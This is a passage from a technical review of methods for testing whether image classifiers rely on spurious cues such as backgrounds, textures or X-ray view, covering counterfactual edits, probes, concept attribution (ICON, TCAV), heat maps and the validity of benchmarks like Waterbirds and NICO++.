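*Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) introduced the best-known background test, the Backgrounds Challenge, built from ImageNet photographs in nine broad classes, such as dogs, insects and vehicles. The researchers cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs. Each background comes from a photograph of the object's own class in the Mixed-Same set, and of a random class in the Mixed-Rand set. The background gap is the accuracy on Mixed-Same minus the accuracy on Mixed-Rand.

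These are the results for two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on all of ImageNet and one only on the nine classes:

| Test set | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Mixed-Same | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Mixed-Rand | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background gap, in points | 6.0 | 14.3 |

Of the 19.9 points the ImageNet network loses, it loses 13.9 even when the new background is of the right class, which leaves a gap of 6 points. Without Mixed-Same, the whole loss would seem to be due to the background. Rough edges, odd lighting and objects of the wrong size for the scene probably explain much of the 13.9-point loss, though some of it could be real reliance on details of the original background. Across all the networks tested, the gap was 6 to 14 points after training on ImageNet and 13 to 22 after training on the nine classes.

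Xiao and colleagues also searched for the worst background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, they found at least one background that made the classifier predict the background's class. This percentage is based on the most harmful background for each object, so it grows with the number of backgrounds tried, whereas the gap measures the effect of an average background.

### Setting texture against shape

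In 2019, Geirhos and other researchers introduced the cue-conflict test, which uses images that combine one object's shape with another's texture. They made the images with style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. Networks trained on ImageNet mostly classified the images by texture, while people mostly classified them by shape. The finding became one of the most cited in the field.

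*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* finds several faults in the test. The 1,280 images come from only 160 shape pictures and 48 texture pictures. The supposedly pure textures often contain outlines, and one cue may obscure the other, as when an elephant's skin hides the shape of a keyboard. People shown the images agreed poorly about the textures, scoring 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

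Shape bias also does not measure how often a network recognises either cue. A network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures has a shape bias of 80%, the same as one that recognises 80% and 20%. Another problem is that the usual scoring considers only a few candidate labels. When all of ImageNet's labels were allowed, convolutional networks named the shape in 4% of the images and the texture in 21%.

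The replacement benchmark has 6,000 images, each showing only one cue. The shapes come from ten classes that people recognise by shape, such as clocks, and the textures from ten that they recognise by texture, such as strawberries. A network's sensitivity to a cue is the average of 1/r, where r is the rank of the correct label among all its predictions. Texture accounted for 0.49 of a standard ResNet-50's total sensitivity, compared with a texture preference of 0.77 on the old images.

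The two figures measure different things, because the new images test how well a network recognises each cue alone, while the old ones test which cue it favours when the two conflict. The 0.49 also depends on the researchers' choice of classes and images, which they selected to make both cues easy to recognise. The benchmark is more useful for comparing networks. For instance, adversarial training, which trains a network to withstand tiny malicious changes to the pixels, greatly increased shape preference on the old test but didn't increase sensitivity to either cue on the new one. The old result therefore didn't mean that these networks had become better at using shape.

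### Generating the other image

Researchers can change a square or a background by cutting and pasting, but they can't change the way an X-ray was taken like this. For cues of that kind, they use diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into images in small steps. To edit a real X-ray, the model typically adds some noise to it and then removes the noise, guided by an instruction such as a text prompt.

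*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* applies this to the X-ray view, which can correlate with disease because the sickest patients can't stand for the usual one. The researchers generated a version of every test image with a different view and measured the flip rate, which is how often the classifier's decision changed at a threshold of 0.5. As a control, they also measured the flip rate after mirroring the original, shifting it slightly or altering its colours, because a classifier that is sensitive to any small disturbance would have a high flip rate in both cases.

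The mirrored images don't control for everything. A generated X-ray may contain faint traces of the generator that a mirrored one lacks, so regenerating each image with its view unchanged would be a closer comparison. Mirroring also isn't quite neutral, because it puts the heart on the wrong side of the chest. When the researchers trained classifiers on generated images to reduce their reliance on the view, they tested them with a different generator, because a classifier might otherwise have passed merely by adapting to the first generator's style.

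*MedDiME* (2026) removes pacemakers from chest X-rays, which is a convenient test because anyone can see whether the pacemaker is gone. *RoentMod* (2025) adds signs of one disease to a real X-ray to test whether a model that scores several diseases at once treats those signs as evidence of another disease. It concludes that leading models of this kind may do so.

That conclusion depends on the generator adding one disease and nothing else. Goyal and colleagues warned that an earlier kind of generator may add cars when asked for bicycles if the two often appear together in its training data. If a generator adds a little fluid around the lungs whenever it enlarges a heart, a classifier that correctly detects the fluid will appear to use the heart. The edited images then contain the same correlation that the researcher wants to break.

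### Removing a cue partway through the network

All these edits change the image before the network processes it. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) asked how far into the network a cue's effect can still be removed. They used a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer for each of two datasets, Waterbirds and UrbanCars.

Each image was paired with a version in which the cue was changed. In Waterbirds, the second version showed the same bird against the opposite background. In UrbanCars, it had either a different background or no object beside the car. A pair was kept only if the edit lowered the score of the originally predicted class by at least 0.5, measured before conversion to a probability, but the predicted class didn't have to change.

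They then ran the network on both images. At one layer, they took the internal values at the cue's location in the original and replaced them with those from the partner, leaving the rest alone. The remaining layers computed a new score. The share of the cue's effect that this removes is

W = ( s_original − s_replaced ) / ( s_original − s_partner ).

Suppose the waterbird score is 4.0 for a bird on water and 1.0 for the same bird on land. If replacing the background's values at an early layer gives a score of 1.3, W is 0.9. If replacing them at a late layer gives 3.7, W is 0.1, and almost all of the water's effect remains. Wang and Lu call a cue "locked in" from the first of three consecutive measured layers at which W is 0.2 or less.

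| Data set | Network | Pairs with lock-in | Median depth of lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 90.8% | 61% |
| Waterbirds | Vision transformer | 93.1% | 57% |
| UrbanCars | ResNet-50 | 86.2% | 66% |
| UrbanCars | Vision transformer | 89.4% | 62% |

In 80% to 89% of pairs, the difference between the two runs began to spread beyond the cue's location before W collapsed. The best layer for correcting the prediction usually came before lock-in. Corrections before lock-in gave a worst-group accuracy 6.1 to 8.6 points higher than the best corrections after it.

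The classifiers "keep using visual cues after they are removed", as the paper's subtitle puts it, because by the middle of the network information about the water has already reached the values at the bird's location, which the replacement doesn't change. Some lock-in is inevitable in a standard vision transformer, because its final decision uses only a separate summary value, called the class token, which Wang and Lu never replaced. Changing the image's own values after the last layer therefore can't affect the decision. But the architecture doesn't require lock-in to come as early as 57% of the way through.

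The percentages are weak evidence of how much these networks rely on backgrounds, because Wang and Lu had already discarded the pairs in which the cue made little difference. But they do mean that someone who blanks out a cue's location at a late layer and sees no change in the prediction can't conclude that the network didn't use the cue.

### The object alone and the cue alone

Another design completely separates the two kinds of evidence. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (*Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, 2026) placed pictures of clothing from ten classes on small photographs and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background, or a tint over the whole image. The shortcut matched the clothing in 50%, 80% or 95% of the 20,000 training images.

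They tested each network on two diagnostic sets, one showing only the clothing on a plain background and the other showing only the shortcut. On the shortcut set, a prediction counts as correct if it is the class that the shortcut stands for. Foreground preference is the accuracy on the clothing set minus the accuracy on the shortcut set. For an ordinarily trained ResNet-18, this preference was negative for the square at all three correlation strengths. For backgrounds and tints, it was mostly positive at 50%, close to zero at 80% and increasingly negative towards 95%.

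A negative preference doesn't prove that a classifier would follow the shortcut when it conflicts with the clothing. If a square matches the class half the time, each of the other nine classes goes with that square only 5.6% of the time. Even an ideal classifier would therefore always guess the square's class on the shortcut-only images and score 100%. Its accuracy on clothing alone would be lower if some of the clothes are hard to tell apart. But when an image contains both, the square makes its class only 9 times as likely as any other, and a clearly visible boot would outweigh that. If the square matched the class 95% of the time, its class would be 171 times as likely.

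Dembinsky and colleagues also measured accuracy with randomly assigned shortcuts, which shows what happens when the shortcut and the intended features conflict. The ordinary network's accuracy fell as the training correlation rose, most steeply for squares and tints. Together with the results on the diagnostic sets, this is good evidence that the network relied on the shortcuts at the higher correlations.

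The study evaluated explanation-guided training, which uses a mask of the object to train a network to rely on the object rather than its surroundings. Some versions use a saliency map, which shows how strongly each pixel influences the score, and penalise influence outside the object. Others change the training images, for example by adding copies of each object without its surroundings.

| What the training changes | Largest average gain in accuracy with random shortcuts | Main effect |
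|---|---|---|
| The saliency map | 1.6 points | Up to 14 points more of the map's weight on the object |
| The training images | 4.8 points | More reliance on the object, mainly with squares and strongly correlated backgrounds |

A saliency map can shift to highlight the object while the network's behaviour changes much less. Judging these networks by their saliency maps would have led to the wrong choice of method. The tint was the hardest shortcut to correct because it also covers the clothing, and a mask can't separate the two. The researchers report choosing the strength of each method by its accuracy with random shortcuts, so the gains are probably somewhat overstated.

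### Removing a cue is not the same as reversing it

Removing a cue from an image shows whether it supported the prediction, while replacing it with a contrary cue shows whether the replacement can overturn the prediction. Suppose a network predicts "waterbird" when its total evidence for that class is positive. The bird contributes 0.8, water adds 1, land subtracts 1 and a plain grey background adds nothing. Replacing water with grey lowers the total from 1.8 to 0.8 and leaves the prediction unchanged, but replacing it with land lowers the total to −0.2 and changes the prediction.

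| Background | Total | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Water | 1.8 | Waterbird |
| Grey | 0.8 | Waterbird |
| Land | −0.2 | Landbird |

For birds like this one, replacing the water with land changes the score twice as much as removing it, and flips every prediction where removal flips none. Wang and Lu describe their Waterbirds counterpart images as having the cue removed, but these images show the opposite background, so the measured effect includes the influence of the new background. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) more helpfully treats conflict and suppression as separate ways for a classifier to fail.

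Removal also assumes that a neutral state exists. A network trained only on lakes and forests may respond to a grey background as it does to water. Every training image in UrbanCars has an object beside the car, so an image without one is unusual. Replacement at least uses backgrounds like those in the training data, and it is the better choice when a cue always takes one of a few familiar values. Removal is more natural when the cue is something most images lack, such as a pen mark or a pacemaker.

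### Checking the edit

An edit can leave traces, produce an image unlike anything in the training data, or damage the core feature. Controls such as Mixed-Same address the first two problems by making a similar edit without changing the information in the cue. They work only if both sets of edited images are equally unnatural. A duck pasted onto a different lake may look more natural than one pasted onto a kitchen floor, for reasons unrelated to the class.

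To make sure their edits left the core feature intact, Wang and Lu checked that the pixels outside the edited area stayed the same to within rounding error. They also compared the objects in each pair using a separate network, and inspected 100 pairs for each data set and type of edit, revising the procedure if more than 5% had visible faults. These checks suit pasted backgrounds but are less useful for a generated X-ray, where the whole image may change slightly and nobody knows exactly which pixels belong to the disease.

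Another check is whether the object is still recognisable after the edit. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on Mixed-Rand images, and its accuracy varied by at most 3.8 points across five test sets that showed the same objects on different backgrounds. The cut-out objects therefore still contained enough information for recognition, so damage to the objects doesn't explain the much larger losses in accuracy of ordinary networks.

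People can serve the same purpose. Burgert and colleagues showed 20 participants the shuffled photographs on which ResNet-50 kept only 28% of its accuracy. The participants kept 76% of theirs, and a ResNet-50 trained with a more modern procedure kept 62%. The objects were clearly still recognisable after shuffling, although training on images with similar distortions may have helped the newer network.

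Diagnostic images can also leak information. To make their background-only images, Dembinsky and colleagues filled the clothing area with the average background to avoid leaving an object-shaped hole. But if the filled area keeps the outline of a shirt, a network can still recognise the shirt. In one of their training methods, they instead covered the object with a circle, which hides the outline better.

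### Cues that have no clean edit

Age and sex affect too much of the body to be changed with a simple edit to the image. Goyal and colleagues discuss a classifier that recognises doctors in photographs. Measuring the effect of sex would require replacing each male doctor with a woman in the same clothes and position, which is difficult but well defined. The equivalent edit to a chest X-ray is less clearly defined, because sex affects the breast tissue, the size of the heart and the shape of the ribcage, and some of these also matter for diagnosis.

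A researcher then has to decide what "the same patient with a different sex" means. An edit that keeps the heart the same size measures the effect of the other visible signs of sex, while an edit that also resizes the heart measures the total effect, including changes that a good classifier ought to notice. Two generators could differ in whether they resize the heart, without anyone having specified it, and so produce different flip rates for the same classifier.

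An alternative is to remove the attribute from the network's internal values and leave the image unchanged. Vigneshwaran, Stanley and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating Shortcut Utilization in Deep Learning Disease Classification through Counterfactual Analysis*, using a classifier that detects Parkinson's disease in brain scans from 835 people at nine sites. Removing site from the second-to-last layer lowered the AUC from 0.74 to 0.65, while removing sex changed it by only 0.004. This method doesn't require generating a realistic image of a brain of the other sex, but it does require a model of how site and sex affect the network's internal values, and that model can be wrong in the same ways as an image generator.

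## Looking for the cue inside the network

Each layer of a network turns an image into a list of numbers, called activations, and researchers can search these numbers for traces of a cue. But a layer can contain such traces even if the cue doesn't affect the prediction.

### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts the cue from a layer's activations. To train one, a researcher runs images labelled with the cue through the trained network, records the activations at one layer and fits a classifier such as logistic regression to them. If the probe can distinguish water from land in new images, the layer contains information about the background.

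Suppose a layer produces two numbers, h₁ and h₂. h₁ is +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, and h₂ is +1 on water and −1 on land. If the network's score equals h₁, a probe can recover the background perfectly from h₂, even though the background has no effect on the score.

Trained networks behave similarly. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) trained some networks on data where sex almost always matched the label, and others on roughly balanced data. For the photographs and X-rays, only 50 of the 10,000 biased training images broke this match. They then used balanced test images to probe the networks' second-to-last layer for the person's sex.

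| Task | Network | Probe AUC, biased training | Probe AUC, balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair (celebrity photographs) | ResNet-50 | 0.982 | 0.972 |
| Blond hair (celebrity photographs) | InceptionV3 | 0.944 | 0.942 |
| Fluid around the lungs (X-rays) | ResNet-50 | 0.924 | 0.909 |
| Fluid around the lungs (X-rays) | InceptionV3 | 0.877 | 0.758 |
| Alzheimer's disease (brain scans) | ResNet-50 | 0.793 | 0.756 |

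The biased ResNet-50 for hair colour had a worst-group accuracy of about 21%, and the balanced one did far better, yet the probe's results for the two were nearly the same. The InceptionV3 trained on X-rays was the only model in which balancing the data made the patient's sex much harder for the probe to detect.

A probe can also appear to find a cue that the layer doesn't represent. Suppose the layer contains only h₁, the kind of bird. On photographs where 95% of the birds are on their usual background, a probe for the background can reach 95% accuracy by predicting water for every waterbird and land for every landbird. On a balanced set, its accuracy would fall to 50%. Probing on balanced images therefore avoids this second error, but not the first.

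### Concept activation vectors

Concept activation vectors are meant to measure whether a network uses a cue, as well as whether its activations contain the cue. The vector is a direction in the space of activations that leads from images without the cue to images with it. A researcher can take this direction from a probe, or subtract the average activations for images without the cue from the average for images with it. The researcher then calculates whether the class score would rise if the activations moved slightly in that direction. The usual measure, called TCAV, is the share of images for which the class score would rise. A TCAV of 0.5 means no consistent effect.

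The direction found for a cue may also contain part of the core feature, so moving along it can change the class score even if the network ignores the cue. In the example with two numbers, suppose the classes are equally common and 95% of the images are aligned. The average of h₁ is then 0.9 on water and −0.9 on land, because most birds on water are waterbirds. Subtracting the land averages from the water averages gives the direction (1.8, 2). Moving along it raises h₁, and so the waterbird score, in every image. A network that ignores water therefore gets the maximum TCAV score for water, which is 1.

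Something similar may explain why a concept method gave colour a score of 1.0 in Goyal and colleagues' experiment with coloured bars, although recolouring the bars did not change the classifier's output. The score also does not reflect the size of the effect, so a negligible rise in every image counts as much as a large one.

Correlated cues can also get mixed up with each other. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) describe an example from celebrity photographs, where almost everyone with a beard or a necktie is a man. The vectors for beards and neckties point in nearly the same direction, and editing generated faces with the necktie vector also adds moustaches.

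### Last-layer retraining

A network that predicts from the background often still contains the core feature, as Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They took networks trained in the ordinary way and retrained only the last layer on a small data set with equal numbers of images from each group. This improved accuracy in the worst groups.

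The last layer only computes weighted sums of the activations it receives, so retraining it can help the network recognise birds only if the earlier layers already supply the necessary information. In the example, a network with the score h₁ + 2h₂ always classifies by the background, but changing the weight on h₂ from 2 to 0 makes it classify every image correctly.

The features may still be worse than those of a network trained without the correlation. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tried last-layer retraining on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They concluded that it can raise worst-group accuracy but that the retrained networks remain susceptible to spurious correlations.

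### Training different layers on different data

In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) describe an experiment that can distinguish damage to the features from bad weights in the last layer. They trained networks on clean data, where backgrounds were random, and on skewed data, where they replaced 127 in 128 images with a version whose background matched the bird. They also trained hybrids, with some layers learning from clean data and the rest from skewed data. All the layers trained in parallel, with the same settings and equal amounts of data.

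These are the error rates on clean test images for a pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds. The two middle rows are calculated from the shares that Tsoy and Konstantinov report.

| Data for all layers except the last | Data for the last layer | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 2.1% |
| Clean | Skewed | about 2% |
| Skewed | Clean | about 7% |
| Skewed | Skewed | 18.2% |

Training the last layer on clean data removes about two thirds of the extra error, which supports Kirichenko and colleagues. The remaining third is due to the features. More surprisingly, in the second row, training the last layer on skewed data did almost no harm when the earlier layers had learned from clean data, even though the background predicted the label almost perfectly in that skewed data. The background was presumably still readable from those features, but much less prominent than the bird.

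Tsoy and Konstantinov divided each network into six blocks, trained the early blocks on clean data and the later ones on skewed data, and moved the boundary from block to block. They call the reduction in error from training the early blocks on clean data "spurious feature encoding". In the ResNet-18, encoding built up gradually across the blocks on Waterbirds, but on the celebrity photographs about 65% of it came from the block just before the final layer. Vision transformers generally encoded cues earlier than convolutional networks.

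The error that remains when the later blocks train on clean data is called "core feature forgetting". When the cue was most common, 67% to 88% of this error came from the last layer. The name is a little misleading for that share, because the feature is still available in the previous layer and the last layer gives it too little weight.

No single block was responsible for the shortcut. On small photographs watermarked with a digit, training one block on skewed data and the rest on clean data produced at most 10% of the extra error, while training one block on clean data and the rest on skewed data removed as much as 76% of it. The blocks evidently adapt to one another. *Measuring the Layer-Wise Impact of Image Shortcuts on Deep Model Features* reports a similar experiment with patches, in which cues in every image of a class affected deeper layers more than cues in only some of the images.

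Like other experiments with retraining, this one measures a training procedure rather than a finished network.

### Dividing up a layer's variance

ICON, the method of Rane and colleagues, works on a finished network and takes the correlations among cues and labels into account. It divides the variance of a layer, meaning the variation in its activations from image to image, among a list of named concepts. The list includes the label, which stands in for whatever the network has legitimately learned about the task. The researcher needs a few hundred images with every concept recorded, and first puts all the activations and concepts on the same scale. The calculation then has five steps:

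1. Partial least squares, a standard statistical method, finds a weighted sum of activations and a weighted sum of concepts that have the largest possible covariance. Together they form a component.
2. The method subtracts what this component accounts for and looks for another in the remainder. It stops when a new component would add less than 1% of the total squared covariance between activations and concepts.
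3. For each component, it calculates V, the share of the layer's variance that the component carries.
4. It predicts the component's activations by regression, adding the concepts one at a time, starting with the one that has the largest weight in the component. Each concept gets credit only for the increase in R² when it enters.
5. It adds up each concept's credit over all the components:

share of concept k = Σᵢ Vᵢ · (increase in R² from concept k in component i).

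The remainder is the unexplained share, so the shares for each layer add up to 1. This makes them comparable between layers, unlike probe accuracies.

The order in step 4 matters a lot when concepts are correlated. Suppose one component accounts for 40% of a layer's variance and depends on the background alone, which explains half of the component's variation. Suppose also that bird type has a correlation of 0.9 with the background.

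| | Background enters first | Kind of bird enters first |
|---|---|---|
| Share for the background | 20% | 4% |
| Share for the kind of bird | 0% | 16% |
| Unexplained | 80% | 80% |

The background has the larger weight here, so ICON uses the first column and gets the right answer. But the component's correlation with the background (0.71) is only slightly higher than its correlation with the kind of bird (0.64). If 10% of the background labels were wrong, the first correlation would drop to 0.57. The kind of bird would then enter first and receive 16%, leaving about 1% for the background. Giving shared variance to the strongest concept reduces false alarms, but it can hide a shortcut whose labels are noisy.

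### Testing ICON where the answer is known

Rane and colleagues first tested ICON on simulated images whose causal graph they had written. Only 15 of the 100 concepts affected the images. They trained 90 networks and found the true importance of each concept at each layer by setting the concept to different values and measuring how the activations changed. A method's error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the true shares of importance and its estimates, so an error of 0.34 means the method misallocated about a third of the total importance.

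| Layer | ICON | Best of seven other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Two before the output | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| One before the output | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Output | 0.15 | 0.14 |

At the output, the best method was partial R², the drop in explained variance when one concept is removed from a regression on all of them. Ordinary regression works well there because the output is a single number. ICON has the advantage in the wide inner layers. It needed about 250 images to reach its usual accuracy, while partial R² needed about 5,000 to match it at the layer before the output.

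The probes failed mostly by assigning importance to irrelevant concepts. When the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that probes assigned to the irrelevant ones grew 8 to 12 times, compared with at most 1.2 times with ICON.

The true shares also show how much a network discards. Thirteen of the concepts were visible in the images but unrelated to the label. They accounted for 72% to 84% of the total true importance two layers before the output, but only 1% to 2% at the output. A large share at an inner layer is therefore no better evidence of reliance than a successful probe, unless the share persists to the output.

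The second test used photographs of skin lesions. The researchers trained ten networks, adding an artificial microscope lens to between 0% and 90% of the melanoma images. They measured how much each network gained from the lens as the difference between its accuracy on images with the lens added at the training rate and its accuracy on images without it. This gain rose from 0.2 points with the lens in 10% of melanomas to 7.0 points at 90%. ICON's share for the lens at the output rose from about 0% to 43% over the ten networks. (These shares leave out the unexplained part, which was roughly half of the variance at the output in the two networks for which they report it.)

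They then analysed the network trained without the lens, using sets of images in which the lens appeared in more and more of the melanomas. ICON attributed a share of less than 1% to the lens in the last two layers, however strong the correlation. The share attributed by the probe rose with the correlation, to as much as 12%, while the scores from concept activation vectors stayed high and fluctuated.

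The right answer in this test is an assumption, because a network can respond to something absent from its training data. For example, a dark ring around the image might resemble a feature of melanoma. Comparing the network's scores for the same lesions with and without the lens would have shown whether the ring affected them.

### Alcohol, age and brain scans

Rane and colleagues also applied ICON to two networks trained on scans from the UK Biobank, for which nobody knows the true shares. The first distinguished binge drinkers from people who never binge with 60.0% accuracy. At the output, ICON attributed a larger share to sex than to any other concept, and almost nothing further to the drinking label. The probe also gave high scores to drinking and several health-related concepts.

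As a check, they retrained the network on data where drinking and sex were uncorrelated. Its accuracy fell to 53.3%, so it lost two thirds of its advantage over guessing. The correlation between sex and drinking was 0.23 in the original data, so a rule that called every man a binge drinker and every woman a non-drinker would have been right about 61% of the time, at least as often as the original network.

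The second network predicted people's ages, with an average error of 2.9 years. ICON attributed 77% of the variance in its output to age and less than 1% to all the other concepts combined. The probe produced a long list of other concepts, with employment status at the top. This is unsurprising, because retired people are older, so employment status can be guessed fairly well from the predicted age.

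The researchers took the five concepts that each method ranked highest after age, which gave eight distinct concepts. For each one, they tested whether the prediction depended on it once age and the other seven were known. Because they ran eight tests, they counted a result as significant only if its p-value was below 0.00625.

| Concept | ICON share | Probe score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the scan | 0.004 | 0.001 | below 0.001 |
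| Reaction time | 0.001 | 0.082 | below 0.001 |
| Frequency of drinking | 0.001 | 0.007 | below 0.001 |
| Position of the scanner table | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.48 |
| Blood pressure | 0.001 | 0.072 | 0.0065 |
| Household income | 0.000 | 0.072 | 0.011 |
| Sex | 0.000 | 0.108 | 0.44 |
| Employment status | 0.000 | 0.360 | 0.15 |

The three concepts that passed were the three that ICON ranked highest. But blood pressure narrowly missed the threshold, and ICON's ranking depends on tiny differences between shares near zero. The check is therefore stronger evidence that employment and sex matter little than that the exact order is correct.

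In another check, they compared the network's error on people for whom a concept was unrelated to age with its error on a matched group. The average error differed by less than 0.07 years for all six concepts they could test. They couldn't test scan date or employment status, the concepts ranked highest by ICON and the probe, because some combinations with age were missing, such as retired people in the youngest groups.

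ICON left about 22% of the variance in the predicted ages unexplained. This could come from a cue missing from the list or equally from ordinary prediction error, since the predictions don't match the true ages exactly.

A cue missing from the list can appear only in the unexplained share, and a cue that affects the activations nonlinearly can also appear there. The network that flags X-rays with either a printed marker or sloping collarbones, but not both, is an extreme case. Neither feature alone correlates with the network's output, so ICON would give each a share of zero at the output. Rane and colleagues recommend following up ICON's results with targeted tests, because it measures only correlations.

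### Intervening on concepts

Changing a concept inside the network gives more direct evidence of reliance than measuring the concept's correlations. *Representation Is Not Reliance*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, combines such changes with automatic concept discovery, which finds recurring visual patterns in a network's activations without a predefined list of concepts.

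In a network trained on biased data, the patterns identified as shortcuts predicted the label while the bias was present and stopped doing so when the data changed. The same patterns were also distinguishable in a network trained without the bias, where they predicted the label again once the test data contained the shortcut correlation. So both networks represented the cue. The patterns regained their predictive value because of the test data, so a probe would have given misleading evidence of reliance. The interventions distinguish reliance from representation, because weakening the patterns changed how much the predictions depended on them.

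An intervention that has no effect is harder to interpret. Achara and colleagues removed the direction for sex from their biased classifiers, which did badly on people whose sex conflicted with the label, but performance didn't change. Other directions may have carried the same information. Similarly, Wang and Lu found that replacing a cue's activations where it appeared in the image had little effect once later layers had spread the cue's information to other locations.

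### Heat maps

A saliency map, or heat map, highlights the parts of an image that influence the network's output. Grad-CAM, a common method, calculates one from the activations and gradients of a late convolutional layer. Heat maps are good at locating a cue that is separate from the core feature, such as a ruler beside a lesion. They are less useful when the two overlap. A bright area over the lungs could mean that the network detects fluid or breast tissue in front of the lungs, and the map doesn't show which.

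People also usually inspect heat maps one image at a time. Achara and colleagues developed OSCAR to compare them across a whole data set, including for cues that people can't see. It uses three networks: the one being tested, one trained for the same task on balanced data, and one trained to predict the cue, such as the patient's sex. OSCAR divides each network's heat map for each test image into regions and ranks the regions by average brightness. It then takes each region's median rank across all the images, which gives one profile per network.

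The profiles of the tested network and the sex network may agree only because both networks concentrate on the middle of the image. OSCAR therefore predicts each of these profiles from the balanced network's profile and correlates the residuals. A high partial correlation means that the tested network and the sex network differ from the balanced network in the same regions. Multiplying the two standardised residuals in each region shows which regions contribute most to the correlation.

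For ResNet-50 networks trained on the biased data, the partial correlations were about 0.96 for hair colour, 0.91 for fluid around the lungs and 0.89 for Alzheimer's disease. As the researchers added conflicting images to the training data, the correlations fell and worst-group accuracy rose. With 40% conflicting images, the correlation was near zero for fluid around the lungs and negative for hair colour. The measure therefore tracks reliance on the shortcut, but a value of zero doesn't have a fixed meaning.

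Two networks can also use the same region for different reasons, so agreement about location is only indirect evidence. The p-values are probably too small as well, because OSCAR obtains them by shuffling regions as if they were independent. Grad-CAM stretches a ResNet-50 heat map of only 49 values over the whole image, so even the 196 regions in OSCAR's coarser grid are not independent.

To test whether the regions mattered, the researchers reduced the weight of activations in the regions associated with sex and increased it in those associated with the task. Worst-group accuracy for hair colour rose from 21% to 75% in the ResNet-50. When they shifted the same weights to the wrong places, accuracy stayed at 21% on average. This is good evidence that the map marked something the network used, although changing both sets of weights at once doesn't show how much each contributed. On X-rays,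 worst-group accuracy rose only from 26% to 30% in one network and fell slightly in the other, perhaps because the signs of sex are spread over much of the chest.

### Checking attributions against accuracy gaps

An attribution method scores each concept for its influence on a prediction, and these scores need checking against the network's behaviour. Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) did this in *Hide and Seek* for their own method, which doesn't need access to the network's internals. A model that matches images with text finds 50 images that fit a phrase such as "a person smiling" and locates the matching patches. The method then hides those patches and measures how much the probability of the class falls. The concept's score is the average fall divided by the standard deviation of the falls.

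They compared these scores with reference values, which they also obtained by hiding concepts, but with separate outlines of where each concept appears. The rank correlation was between 0.42 and 0.62 on celebrity faces, compared with at most 0.32 for TCAV. They acknowledge that the similarity between the method and its reference may favour the method.

So they added a check that doesn't depend on hiding anything. They put a block, coloured by class, into 0% to 100% of the training images in steps of 10%, and trained a classifier at each of the 11 rates. They measured how much each classifier relied on the blocks by comparing its accuracy on images without blocks to its accuracy on a set with blocks at the same rate as in training. The more a classifier relies on the block, the less it should depend on real concepts such as smiling or hair colour, so the average size of the scores for these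 concepts should shrink.

| Method | Correlation with the gap, celebrity faces | Correlation with the gap, everyday scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Hide and Seek | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| TCAV | 0.27 | −0.42 |
| Imitation by a concept-based model, three versions | −0.84 to 0.71 | −0.63 to −0.28 |

(The gap is negative and grows more so as reliance increases, so a positive correlation is the right result.)

Hide and Seek was the only method that gave the right result on both data sets. But the check averages over all the real concepts, so a method that confused smiles with hats could still pass. It also never scores the coloured block itself. The skin-lesion test of Rane and colleagues is more direct in this respect, because it compares the accuracy gained from an artefact with the share ICON gives to that artefact.

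## Whether the standard benchmarks measure shortcut reliance

A benchmark is a data set and a score for comparing methods. Benchmarks for shortcut reliance usually score worst-group accuracy on a public data set such as Waterbirds, and researchers use the score to decide which training methods make networks rely less on a cue. Whether the score supports that conclusion depends on what makes the worst group hard, which differs between benchmarks.

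### Benchmarks that disagree

*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared published worst-group accuracies for 22 training methods. Scores on Waterbirds correlated only mildly with scores on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs where the task is to classify hair colour and the cue is the person's sex. Waterbirds scores correlated negatively with scores on NICO++, which shows objects in varied surroundings. The best method on Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues' last-layer retraining, was the second worst on NICO++. Scores averaged 78.4% on Waterbirds and 37.8% on NICO++, with standard deviations of about 6 points on both, so they were not all bunched near the maximum.

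The top-ranked method can easily change, though. When Bell and colleagues ran the methods themselves, a different one, LISA, came first on Waterbirds, 0.3 points ahead of simple reweighting. On Citybirds, a copy of Waterbirds they built with urban and rural backgrounds, reweighting beat LISA by 2 points. The negative correlation across all the methods is better evidence that the benchmarks rank methods differently than one top method's result on another benchmark.

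The two benchmarks can disagree without either being faulty. *NICO++* (2023) compares nine data sets and presents its own as having the largest change in the kinds of image between training and test, and the smallest change in how images relate to labels. A method that handles unfamiliar surroundings well should do well on that data set, even if it does nothing to stop a classifier from relying on a misleading background.

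### Three requirements and the statistic K

Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a valid benchmark. A model trained in the ordinary way must do much worse on some groups than on others, different methods must get different scores, and the benchmark must agree with similar benchmarks more than with dissimilar ones.

To decide which benchmarks are similar, they train the same architecture twice, once in the ordinary way and once with each image weighted inversely to the size of its group. They then compare how well the two networks predict the labels in the worst test group:

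K = log [ P(Y_w | X_w, reweighted) / P(Y_w | X_w, ordinary) ],

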